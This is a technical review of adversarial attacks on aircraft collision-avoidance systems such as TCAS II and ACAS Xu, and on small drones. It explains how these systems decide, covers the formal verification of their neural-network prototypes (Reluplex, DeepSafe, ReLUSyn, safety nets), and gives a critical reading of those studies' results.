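# Safety risks of adversarial attacks on aircraft collision-avoidance and drone systems

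## Collision-avoidance systems and the inputs an attacker could change

Airborne collision-avoidance systems detect other traffic and direct the crew or the autopilot to stay clear of it. Researchers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder. The system relies on measurements of the intruder's distance, its height and how fast the two aircraft are closing. An adversarial attack falsifies these measurements, so correctly working equipment produces the wrong manoeuvre or none. Small drones are similarly vulnerable because they steer by satellite signals and cameras, and a drone that miscalculates its position can hit an obstacle or come down on someone.

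### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Collision-avoidance systems are the last of several protections against midair collisions. Flight procedures and right-of-way rules keep most aircraft apart, air traffic controllers separate the rest, and pilots watch visually for other aircraft. Rosenkrans (2009), in *Appreciating Value*, quotes official US guidance that calls TCAS II, the system on most airliners, "a last-resort airborne system" and a backup to these other protections.

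Disabling collision avoidance, the last layer of protection, causes harm only if the earlier layers have already failed. But a false advisory can also direct one of two safely separated aircraft towards the other, and the earlier layers then have to restore the separation.

TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) was developed in response to a series of accidents. In its booklet on the system, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces the work back to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Engineers first tried devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft, but gave them up as impractical, largely because two aircraft dodging at the same moment need a radio link to coordinate so that they don't dodge the same way. After a DC-9 and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required TCAS II on larger passenger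 aircraft.

### From radio replies to a resolution advisory

Most aircraft in busy airspace carry a transponder, a radio that replies when a ground radar interrogates it. TCAS II also interrogates these transponders, without relying on ground equipment. It calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the delay before the reply and uses its antenna to estimate a rough direction. It doesn't measure the other aircraft's height, but uses the height reported in the reply. Some newer units track distant aircraft using the positions those aircraft broadcast, with occasional interrogations as a check, but switch to direct interrogation before an intruder is close enough to cause an advisory.

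From successive replies the computer works out the time left until the two aircraft are closest. Engineers call this time tau. With distance in nautical miles and closing speed in knots, it is

$$\tau_{\text{range}} = 3600 \times \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

in seconds, and a similar quotient gives the time until both aircraft are at the same height. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart that close at 480 knots have 30 seconds left. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet the system issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the intruder, at 40 seconds, and a resolution advisory (RA), which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, at 25. The crew in this example already has the first and will get the second in about five seconds, provided that the vertical test is met as well. Since two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can drift very close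 while tau stays large, fixed minimum distances supplement the times.

TCAS II chooses an RA in two steps. It first projects the intruder's path to the closest point of approach and compares what would happen if the ownship climbed or descended, assuming the pilot begins to respond within five seconds. It prefers the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the intruder's altitude where it can. It then picks the mildest instruction that gives the required separation. If the intruder also has TCAS II, the two units exchange messages. If one chooses to climb, it sends a message restricting the other to downward advisories.

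According to the FAA, TCAS II gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder and cannot issue an RA against one that does not report its altitude. It also depends on the reported altitude being accurate, the crew following the RA, and the intruder not manoeuvring in a way that defeats it. In the 2002 collision over Ueberlingen, Germany, one crew flew opposite to its RA, and the designers later made it easier for the system to reverse an RA during an encounter.

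Safety studies in this field count near mid-air collisions (NMACs). *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses the usual definition of an NMAC, which is less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and less than 100 feet of vertical separation at the same time. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. In the FAA's studies, TCAS II had a risk ratio below 0.1. TCAS II itself induces some of the remaining NMACs, even when no one has tampered with its inputs, and an attacker would aim to make these rare cases common.

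### ACAS X and its tables of scores

Engineers wrote the TCAS II logic as rules and thresholds and tuned it using millions of simulated encounters. For its successor family, ACAS X, they specified which outcomes were good or bad and had a computer work out the best advisory for every situation in advance.

The family has a member for each kind of aircraft. ACAS Xa, for airliners, issues climb and descend advisories as TCAS II does, and FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a set of briefing slides, lists interoperability with the older system among its design aims. ACAS Xu, for large unmanned aircraft, adds left and right turns. ACAS sXu is for small unmanned aircraft and ACAS Xr for helicopters. All of them need data about traffic, and ACAS Xa takes its data both from transponder replies and from ADS-B, the broadcast in which an aircraft announces its own position, as EUROCAE's *MOPS for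 ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018) sets out. (EUROCAE is the European standards body for aircraft electronics, and its American counterpart is RTCA.)

The advance computation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. That is a model in which the present state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. Julian and Kochenderfer give the rule for computing the scores:

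$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the state of the encounter, $a$ is an advisory, and $R$ is a reward, which is strongly negative for an NMAC and mildly negative for alerts, reversals and other nuisances. $T$ is the probability that the encounter moves to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the sums converge. The computer starts with every score at zero and applies the rule repeatedly. This produces a table with a score for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system only has to look up the state and choose the advisory with the best score.

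The part most relevant to an adversary is $T$. In Julian and Kochenderfer's open-source system, which is modeled on ACAS Xu, the intruder's turn rate takes its mean value half the time and each of two mild extremes a quarter of the time. This intruder wanders, but it does not chase the ownship or send false data.

ACAS Xu does allow for sensor error. As Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain, a filter turns each uncertain measurement into several possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted score:

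$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\, Q(s^{(i)}, a)$$

Averaging over the possible states helps against ordinary noise, which scatters around the true value. But a well-chosen false signal shifts the whole set of possible states away from the true one, and averaging does not correct that error.

### How two gigabytes became 45 small networks

The full table for ACAS Xu turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues started from a version already reduced by a factor of 180, which still had 120 million states with five scores each and took up over 2 GB. That is too large for certified aircraft computers, which are old designs, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. The team estimated that a version under about 120 MB would fit on legacy equipment.

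The team first tried simpler methods. Block compression, which relies on runs of identical scores, had been enough for an earlier version of ACAS Xa but not for the larger Xu tables. Decision trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table's choice of advisory in more than 6% of states. A single neural network needed only 2.4 MB and disagreed in about 2%. During training, the team penalised an error far more heavily if it could change which advisory ranked first. This is sensible because a slightly wrong score does no harm as long as the ranking stays the same.

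The single network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, a serious fault in a system that may have to consider 30 intruders every second. The team therefore sorted the states by the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values) and the previous advisory (five values), and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one of these networks runs at a time. After some retraining, the array did about as well as the table over 10 million simulated encounters. Its probability of an NMAC was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, though it reversed direction somewhat more often. It also ran slightly faster than the table.

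*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that most later researchers have used. It consists of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers and 300 internal nodes, and takes up less than 3 MB in total. Seven quantities describe an encounter.

| Quantity | Meaning | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | network input |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | network input |
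| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | network input |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | network input |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | network input |
| τ | time until vertical separation is lost | selects the network |
| a_prev | previous advisory | selects the network |

This τ is not the tau of TCAS II, which counts down to the closest approach. Each network returns five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. "Clear of conflict" means that no manoeuvre is needed. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The networks of Katz and colleagues select the advisory with the lowest score, while those of Julian and colleagues use the opposite sign and select the one with the highest.

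### What flies, and what remains research

No aircraft in service uses any of these networks as its collision-avoidance system. Katz and colleagues call them an "early prototype". Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics would be unprecedented. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, were still working with open-source proof-of-concept systems. They estimate that the state spaces of the full ACAS Xa and Xu specifications are up to 10,000 times as large as those of the simplified systems.

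The published standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), divides the software into a module that detects and tracks traffic and a module that chooses the advisory using optimised lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes certified tables as the exact logic used in operation. ACAS Xu has flown in trials on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana. The standard has known defects. According to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025), the committee wanted to carry improvements over from ACAS Xr, but the FAA's programme office lacked the resources to update the Xu document and would only write up what needs to change.

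Most airliners fly with TCAS II, but ACAS Xa is being phased in. The same minutes record a European regulation of February 2025 that introduces ACAS Xa in EU airspace.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 prototype networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the correct advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. Julian and colleagues reported much higher agreement on turns, 90% to 94%, for their single large network. Some of the gap may come from a change of tables rather than from poor learning, since Julian and Kochenderfer describe the prototypes as trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table. An average over all states makes these networks look more accurate than they are on turns, because most states need no manoeuvre.

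Aircraft may also never need the networks. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables into decision diagrams that reproduce every advisory exactly. Christensen and colleagues keep a network but store a correction for each state in which it errs. Both methods remove the disagreement between network and table at the grid points, but neither protects against a false measurement, because even an exact table given the wrong distance returns the advisory for that distance.

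Results about the prototype networks should be kept separate from results about aircraft. The prototypes are public, small and well studied, which makes them good for testing methods. But a flaw in one does not necessarily mean ACAS Xu has a flaw, and finding no flaws in one would not protect an airliner from a false radio signal.

### Small drones

Small consumer and delivery drones usually have no TCAS II and do not interrogate transponders. They find their position from satellite navigation signals and stay level using gyroscopes and accelerometers. Those that can avoid obstacles use cameras and depth sensors, which measure the distance to nearby surfaces from paired images or reflected light or sound.

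Drones differ from airliners in two ways. Much of what a drone measures is its own state, so an attacker doesn't need to invent an intruder aircraft; a false position is enough to send the drone somewhere it should not go. There is also often no person to question false data. An airliner's resolution advisory goes to two pilots who can look outside and talk to a controller, whereas a drone's flight computer turns its position estimate directly into motor commands. However, a small drone is light and carries no passengers, which tends to limit the harm from a crash.

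### Three points of attack

An attacker can change the numbers that enter the decision logic, the signals from which the aircraft derives those numbers, or the physical scene that the sensors observe. These attacks require such different kinds of access that success with one is little evidence of whether the others would work.

Most mathematical work concerns the numbers. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a system's inputs, usually small, that someone has chosen to make the output wrong. For a collision-avoidance network, write the five measurements as a vector $x$ and the score of advisory $a$ as $f_a(x)$. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

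$$\arg\min_a f_a(x+\delta) \neq \arg\min_a f_a(x)$$

and the new advisory is unsafe. Researchers can sometimes prove that no such change exists within a given distance of $x$. The condition that the new advisory be unsafe is easy to forget. Any system that chooses among five advisories has borders between them, tables included, and near a border a tiny change of input flips the answer, often harmlessly, from a weak turn to a strong one in the same direction.

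To change the network's inputs directly, an attacker would need access to the aircraft's computers or internal data links, or to the people and suppliers who maintain them. Anyone with that much access could probably overwrite the advisory itself, so analyses of direct input changes are most useful as a bound on what an outsider might achieve through the sensors. That bound can be loose, because the analyses often assume the attacker can set all five inputs freely, while an outsider who imitates an intruder has no obvious way to change the ownship's speed input. The analyses can also underestimate the attacker. An analysis of a single network holds τ and the previous advisory constant, but in flight a modest error in τ near the edge of an interval switches the system to a different network.

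The signals are easier to reach. Spoofing (sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real) and jamming (drowning real signals in noise) both require a transmitter within range of the receiver, but no physical contact with the aircraft. ACAS Xu is designed to draw on several sources. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) lists the transponder, air-to-air radar, infrared sensors and cameras. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Air-to-Air Radar for Traffic Surveillance* (2020) sets requirements for radar that can detect aircraft without transponders. A false intruder that appears in the transponder data but not on radar could therefore be detected, though testing would be needed to show whether a given installation would reject it.

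False signals also have to be consistent over time. The tracking software calculates speed and heading from successive reports, so the attacker cannot choose distance, direction and speed independently, as the mathematical problem allows. But the perturbation need not be small, and a spoofed intruder may be miles from any real aircraft. Researchers have tried radio attacks of this kind on TCAS II in the laboratory.

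Secrecy about the decision logic offers little protection. At a meeting in October 2024, RTCA (2024) told its committee that buyers of the ACAS X standards would soon be able to obtain source code based on the algorithm description of each variant. Releasing the code is reasonable because manufacturers must implement the logic faithfully, and a defence that failed once an attacker had read the standard would be weak.

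An attacker can change the physical scene without tampering with the electronics or the signals. For a drone with cameras, this might mean placing a printed pattern, a bright light or an object where the drone will look. The sensor works correctly, but the scene has been arranged to mislead the software that interprets it. The attack requires presence near the flight path, at the right time and within view. TCAS II has no camera, so the equivalent is a real aircraft with a working transponder, flown to provoke an advisory or to defeat one. The FAA's warning about intruders that manoeuvre against an RA covers this case, although the FAA surely had careless pilots in mind, not hostile ones.

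### Interference without an attacker

Unintended interference is any signal disturbance not deliberately directed against the aircraft. It can come from a faulty transmitter, reflections, crowded radio channels, or military jamming aimed at someone else. A given disturbance affects the receiver the same way whatever its cause.

TCAS II has always had to handle corrupted and unwanted signals. Replies from aircraft at similar distances overlap and garble one another, signals reflect off flat ground and arrive twice, and the system picks up replies meant for other interrogators. To limit these problems, it uses directional antennas, interrogates at stepped power so that fewer transponders reply at once, and discards replies that do not fit a track. The FAA describes the chance that stray replies will cause the system to track a nonexistent aircraft as extremely remote, but that judgement depends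 on the replies being random. The designers' analysis did not cover an attacker who sends false replies that fit a track, so a good record against interference should not be taken as evidence of security. However, if accidental interference can cause a dangerous effect, an attacker who reproduces the same conditions can cause it too.

### What can go wrong

The gravest outcome is an induced collision, in which a false input leads the system to steer its own aircraft into another (the intruder). Christensen and colleagues point out that a wrong advisory could direct a pilot towards the intruder. For the aircraft to collide, their flight paths would have to meet at the same time, the real intruder would have to hold its course, and pilots and controllers would have to miss the danger or respond too late.

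Suppressing an advisory deprives the crew of a warning they need. The aircraft is then no worse off than one without the system, and the attack does harm only if a real conflict arises while it lasts. An attacker may have to wait a long time for one. But the attack can go unnoticed on board, whereas the system announces a false RA aloud.

Needless manoeuvres are less dramatic and easier for an attacker to cause, because no second aircraft has to be present. They can injure people in the cabin, disrupt an approach or move the ownship towards other traffic. They also reduce the crew's trust in the system. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) describes a NASA exercise in which 12 airline and business-jet pilots talked through advisories near the ground. All said they would have followed the RAs they were shown, and their concerns included that more nuisance alerts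 would add workload and erode trust. The sample was small and the scenarios contained only genuine threats, so the exercise shows that these pilots were inclined to follow RAs, but not how crews would respond to a false one.

The exercise is relevant to whether RAs should be allowed closer to the ground, which is still under discussion. At present, aircraft get no RAs below a certain height, to spare crews false alarms near the runway. After the collision at Washington, DC, the standards committee began considering a lower limit for ACAS Xa, and the NASA team tested a change from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. The pilots wanted lower limits, provided that nuisance alerts did not rise much. Lower limits would protect aircraft at heights where they now have no RAs, but would also let a false intruder trigger an RA closer to the ground. The added protection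 may well justify this risk, but the decision should take the risk into account.

The most common worry with drones is harm to people on the ground, which specialists call ground risk, rather than a collision with another aircraft. A drone that loses its position or misreads an obstacle may hit a building, drift away or fall, endangering people below who have no part in the flight and no warning. The risk depends more on the drone's weight, its speed at impact and the number of people below than on the attack.

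## Mathematical analysis of single decisions by collision-avoidance networks

An induced collision or a suppressed advisory starts with a wrong decision. Researchers can analyze a collision-avoidance network's decisions mathematically because the network is a fixed formula that turns five measurements into five scores. Simulation tests only some of the possible inputs. As Katz and colleagues point out, earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and even that many cannot rule out a faulty advisory between the tested inputs. A solver can prove that no input causes a particular fault, at least over a limited range of inputs, or find one that does.

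The analyses below examine one decision at a time. Whether a wrong advisory leads to a collision also depends on what the network advises in the following seconds.

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an encounter $x$, for a limit $\delta$, if every input $x'$ within that limit gets the same advisory:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; \arg\min_a f_a(x') = \arg\min_a f_a(x)$$

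The subscript ∞ means that the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one measurement. An attacker may therefore change all five measurements at once, each by up to $\delta$. Since the measurements are in feet, radians and feet per second, a single limit makes sense only after rescaling them to similar ranges. If a full circle is scaled to 1, a $\delta$ of 0.1 allows errors of up to 36 degrees in each of the intruder's direction and heading.

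The robustness test checks whether a network's advisory stays the same for inputs near $x$, not whether the advisory is correct. A network can pass while giving the wrong advisory at $x$ and everywhere nearby, and a network that is always correct will fail if $x$ is next to a border where the correct advisory changes. The result therefore depends heavily on which encounters the researchers pick.

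### How a solver proves robustness

Five measurements can take infinitely many values, so a solver cannot try them one by one. Instead, it relies on the simple behavior of the network's internal nodes. Each node is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero otherwise (off). Fixing every unit as on or off reduces the network to a linear formula, and checking whether a linear formula can reach a given value when each input is limited to a range is a routine problem.

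A toy network with one input and one unit illustrates the reasoning. Let $x$ be the rescaled distance to the intruder, and let the unit compute $h = \max(0,\, x - 0.4)$. The score for a turn is $h$, the score for clear of conflict is always 0.1, and the lower score wins. At $x = 0.45$ the turn wins with a score of 0.05. The network is not robust there for $\delta = 0.1$, which covers distances from 0.35 to 0.55, because at $x = 0.55$ the turn scores 0.15 and clear of conflict wins.

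- If the unit is off, the distance is at most 0.4 and the turn scores 0. Clear of conflict cannot win.
- If the unit is on, the turn scores $x' - 0.4$, which exceeds 0.1 as soon as $x'$ exceeds 0.5. The distance 0.52 is a counterexample.

For $\delta = 0.04$, the distances range only from 0.41 to 0.49. The unit is on throughout this range, so the proof needs only one case, which shows that the turn's score never exceeds 0.09.

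The prototype networks have 300 units each and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them by delaying the choice of whether each unit is on or off. It treats the values before and after a unit as two separate numbers, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the same unit has needed repeated repairs (the team set the threshold at five). It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often settles the unit's state without a split, as in the toy example with the smaller $\delta$. After splits on about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges often settled all the others.

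If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. Sometimes the solver runs out of time before reaching either result.

A proof is harder to confirm than a counterexample. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Their proofs are strong evidence, but a certification authority might reasonably ask for an independent check.

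### What Reluplex established

Katz and colleagues first tested several solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Of the four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved none and two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one problem.

They then used Reluplex to test ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance network should have. Two of these require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both properties for all 42 networks to which they were applied, taking about eight hours of computing for one and three and a half for the other. This is the paper's most useful result on suppressed advisories, because it shows that no choice of the five input numbers within the ranges covered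 can make these networks advise "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead. An attacker would have to push the measurements outside those ranges.

One property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even for an intruder far away. Another property requires that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network either continue "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that violates it. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The solver ran out of time on a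 third property, which requires that one network never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. Checking one property of one network could take 50 hours.

For local robustness, the team tested five arbitrary encounters in one network, each at five values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Encounter | Largest δ proved robust | Smallest δ with a counterexample | Time for all five tests |
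|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 0.1 | none found | about 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 47 minutes |
| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 5.7 hours |

In three encounters, the advisory stayed the same at every limit. In the other two, it changed somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05, which on the scale used above means errors of 9 to 18 degrees in the angles, combined with similar shifts in distance and speed. The test counts any change of advisory, even a harmless one. Five encounters in one of 45 networks are far too few to show how robust the networks are in general.

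Larger limits took longer to prove. At encounter 5, the proof took six seconds for a $\delta$ of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network and requires similar scores for every pair of nearby inputs. They could prove it only for small networks.

### Regions chosen from the data

Arbitrary test points may lie next to a border between advisories, where a change of advisory means little. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, tried to avoid this by deriving the regions from data. They took about 2.66 million inputs to one of the ACAS Xu prototypes, with their known advisories, and sorted them into groups of neighbouring points, splitting the groups until each had a single advisory. They then shrank each group's radius to the average distance of its points from the centre, to keep borders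 outside. Finally, they ranked the 7,100 groups with more than one point by density.

In the 40 densest groups, Reluplex searched for inputs that receive a wrong advisory. It checked each wrong advisory separately, which allows partial guarantees. For example, a proof that a region never produces "strong left" is useful even if the solver cannot exclude "weak right".

With 12 hours per group, the solver excluded every wrong advisory in 18 groups and some of them in nine more. It found counterexamples in six groups and reached no result in three. Gopinath and colleagues do not account for the other four of the 40 groups.

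The networks' developers, when shown the counterexamples, set a further condition. A counterexample should have the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network handles correctly, so that only distance and direction differ. Counterexamples in four of the six groups met this condition. Some look alarming, such as a strong left turn where the correct advisory was strong right. The developers confirmed that the errors were valid but described them as small-range or border cases that were neither interesting nor crucial.

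That verdict is plausible, because a left turn and a right turn can be almost equally good in a nearly symmetrical encounter, and the boundary between them has to lie somewhere. But the experts included people who had built the networks, and the paper reports no calculation of where the aircraft would have gone after the wrong turn. An attacker would also look for such boundary cases on purpose.

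Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, extended the analysis to 177 regions with a proof. In 125 of them the network is safe against every wrong advisory, and in the other 52 against specific ones. They print one of the guarantees:

$$\|x - (0.19,\, 0.31,\, 0.28,\, 0.33,\, 0.33)\|_1 \le 0.28 \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{clear of conflict}$$

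The numbers in brackets are the rescaled distance, direction, heading and two speeds at the centre of the region. The subscript 1 means that the sizes of the changes in all five are added together, so an attacker who uses the whole allowance on one measurement cannot change the others. If direction is rescaled so that a full circle equals 1, an error of 100 degrees in direction alone would not change the advisory. That is a large margin, but it applies to an encounter in which no manoeuvre is needed.

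Such proofs probably cover little of the input space. If the follow-up used the same grouping as the first study, the 177 regions correspond to about 2.5% of the groups. The regions are also smaller than the groups they come from. In the first study, Gopinath and colleagues formed groups by straight-line distance. Reluplex cannot handle that distance measure, so they checked a shape that fits inside each group's sphere. In five dimensions, that shape fills only about 5% of the sphere.

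Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained the advisories they took as correct by running the network itself on a grid of inputs and then verifying its answers. If that verification missed a mistake that extended over a whole region, the region would pass as safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are conditional, and suggest a monitor that detects when an input falls outside the proved regions and switches to a fail-safe action. Because there are so few proved regions, the monitor would trigger often.

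### Searching for the smallest change

Robustness proofs start from a limit and ask whether a counterexample exists within it. Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, turned the question round and searched for the smallest change $\Delta x$ that makes a chosen wrong advisory win. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which all constraints are linear and some variables can only be 0 or 1. For a unit with weights $w$, inputs $y$ and offset $b$, the constraints are

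$$w^\top y + b = h - s, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad s \ge 0$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and $s$ absorbs any negative total. A switch with the value 0 or 1 forces either $h$ or $s$ to be zero, which again gives an "on" case and an "off" case. The program then minimises the total of the changes. It can give each measurement its own weight, for an attacker who can falsify some measurements more easily than others.

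Kashyap and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network, changing one to five of its inputs by at most 5 each.

| Inputs changed | Attempts | Successes | Mean search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 hours |

The successes add up to 33 of 140 attempts, while the paper's summary of results gives 32 and its introduction about 40. These attempts counted as successes if the wrong advisory ranked first. When Kashyap and colleagues specified which advisories had to rank first and second, 2 of 16 attempts succeeded. When they specified the order of all five advisories, none of 25 did.

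The attack's failure to control the full ranking of advisories is not reassuring, because the aircraft follows only the top one. Kashyap and colleagues tried to control the full ranking because an attacker might want to avoid contradictory scores, such as strong left in first place and weak right in second, which a monitoring system could detect. Their results suggest that checking the ranking could catch some crude attacks, but they did not test such a check.

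### What the ReLUSyn counts measure

Flipping the network's advisory cannot be harder with five inputs than with four, although the table seems to show that it is. An attacker who can flip the advisory by changing four inputs can do the same with five by leaving the fifth alone. The number of attempts for five inputs is also strange. For one to four inputs, it equals the number of ways to choose the inputs multiplied by the four wrong advisories. That rule gives four attempts for five inputs, not 20, and two successes out of four would not be a decline.

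Unfinished searches may also explain the ACAS Xu results, since Kashyap and colleagues report that the solver often ran out of time on complex networks. Their results for HCAS, a smaller network for horizontal collision avoidance, support this explanation. Searches on HCAS averaged well under a minute, and success rose with the number of inputs, as expected, from 5 of 12 attempts with one input to 11 of 12 with two and 4 of 4 with three. Kashyap and colleagues suspect that small changes are diluted as they pass through the deeper ACAS Xu network. This may be true, but a failed search is evidence of robustness only if the solver finished it.

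The limit of 5 is a more serious problem because the paper gives no unit for it. Kashyap and colleagues say that the network's rescaling step masks small changes in the sensor inputs, which suggests that the limit applies to the raw measurements. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, lists the input ranges for a similar prototype, which help show how large a change of 5 would be in each measurement.

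| Measurement | Range in the prototype | A change of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 499 to 36,656 feet | 0.014% of the range |
| Direction and heading of intruder | a full circle, in radians | 286 degrees |
| Speed of ownship | 100 to 472 feet per second | about 3 knots |
| Speed of intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | about 3 knots |

A five-foot change in distance is trivial compared with the 500 feet that define an NMAC, but a change of up to 286 degrees in either direction covers the whole circle, so the solver can place the intruder anywhere around the ownship. If it moves the intruder from the left side to the right, the advisory should change, and the original lookup table's advisory would change too. The search for the smallest change has the same problem because it treats one foot and one radian (57 degrees) as equal. If the limit applied to rescaled inputs instead,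 5 would be several times the full range of each input and would not constrain the solver. Under either interpretation, the successes do not show that tiny, unnoticeable errors change the network's advisory.

Kashyap and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows all the network's weights, and concede that these are hard to obtain for a safety-critical system. They argue that enough searches finished within seconds to make the attacks practical. For ACAS Xu, however, their average search times suggest that computing an attack during an encounter would take too long. Even with one input, the mean search took 100 seconds, and TCAS II issues its RAs less than a minute before the closest approach. A two-hour search would finish long after the encounter had ended.

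The search times offer little protection, however. The network never changes after installation, so an attacker with a copy could run the searches beforehand for many likely encounters. An attacker also needs only a change that works and escapes notice, not the smallest possible one, and finding such a change is much easier than proving that no smaller one exists.

ReLUSyn therefore shows that someone with full knowledge of such a network can compute inputs that produce a chosen wrong advisory. Its success counts do not measure the probability of a successful attack on an aircraft, because they depend on a limit with no clear meaning and on searches that did not always finish. Kashyap and colleagues also did not calculate whether any of the new advisories would have led to an NMAC.

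### Checks on networks for small drones

One proposed remedy is to measure robustness across a set of networks before installing them. Irfan and colleagues did this for networks trained on the lookup table of an early ACAS sXu prototype. The table has 121 million states and takes up about 2 GB. The 50 networks that replace it take up 792 kB and give the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states.

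Their method resembles DeepSafe but uses boxes instead of spheres. They grouped neighbouring grid points that had the same advisory and enclosed them in boxes containing no grid point with a different advisory, so most borders between advisories fall outside the boxes. The correct advisory for each box comes from the table, so the method checks correctness as well as consistency. If the solver found a counterexample in a box, they cut the box into smaller pieces and tried again, until each side of a piece reached 5% of that measurement's range. The result is the share of each box's volume that they could prove free of errors.

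The analysis excluded five networks that always advise clear of conflict and sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from the other 45. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the volume, 41 of the 45 were above 95%, and the worst was at 67.03%. Every network had adversarial examples. The solver, Marabou, is a later tool by several of Reluplex's creators and took a median of three seconds per box. Verification had become much more practical since the first tests with Reluplex, although these networks are also smaller, with 150 units instead of 300.

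The percentages may overstate the space that errors occupy by a lot, because a piece that contains a single counterexample counts as entirely faulty, and 5% of the range is 18 degrees for an angle. But they understate the risk from an adversary who knows where the faults are. Volume is a fair measure of how often random errors would hit a fault, but such an adversary doesn't choose at random. The risk then depends more on the existence of faults, which every network has, and on whether real signals could push an encounter into one and hold it there. Irfan and colleagues conclude that robustness checks alone cannot guarantee safety in operation, and they went on to analyse whole encounters.

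### Safety nets

Retraining a network to remove one fault may create another, so the solver has to start again. The "safety nets" that Christensen and colleagues studied in August 2026 avoid this by storing corrections for the grid points where the network errs. The grid is finite, so the researchers can find these errors without a solver by running the network on every point and comparing each answer with the table.

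In operation, the system first rounds the measured encounter $x$ to the nearest grid point $g(x)$. If that point is in the set $E$ of known errors, the system returns the table's advisory $T$. Otherwise it asks the network:

$$\text{advisory}(x) = \begin{cases} T(g(x)) & \text{if } g(x) \in E \\ \arg\max_a f_a(g(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These networks choose the action with the highest score. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

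| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
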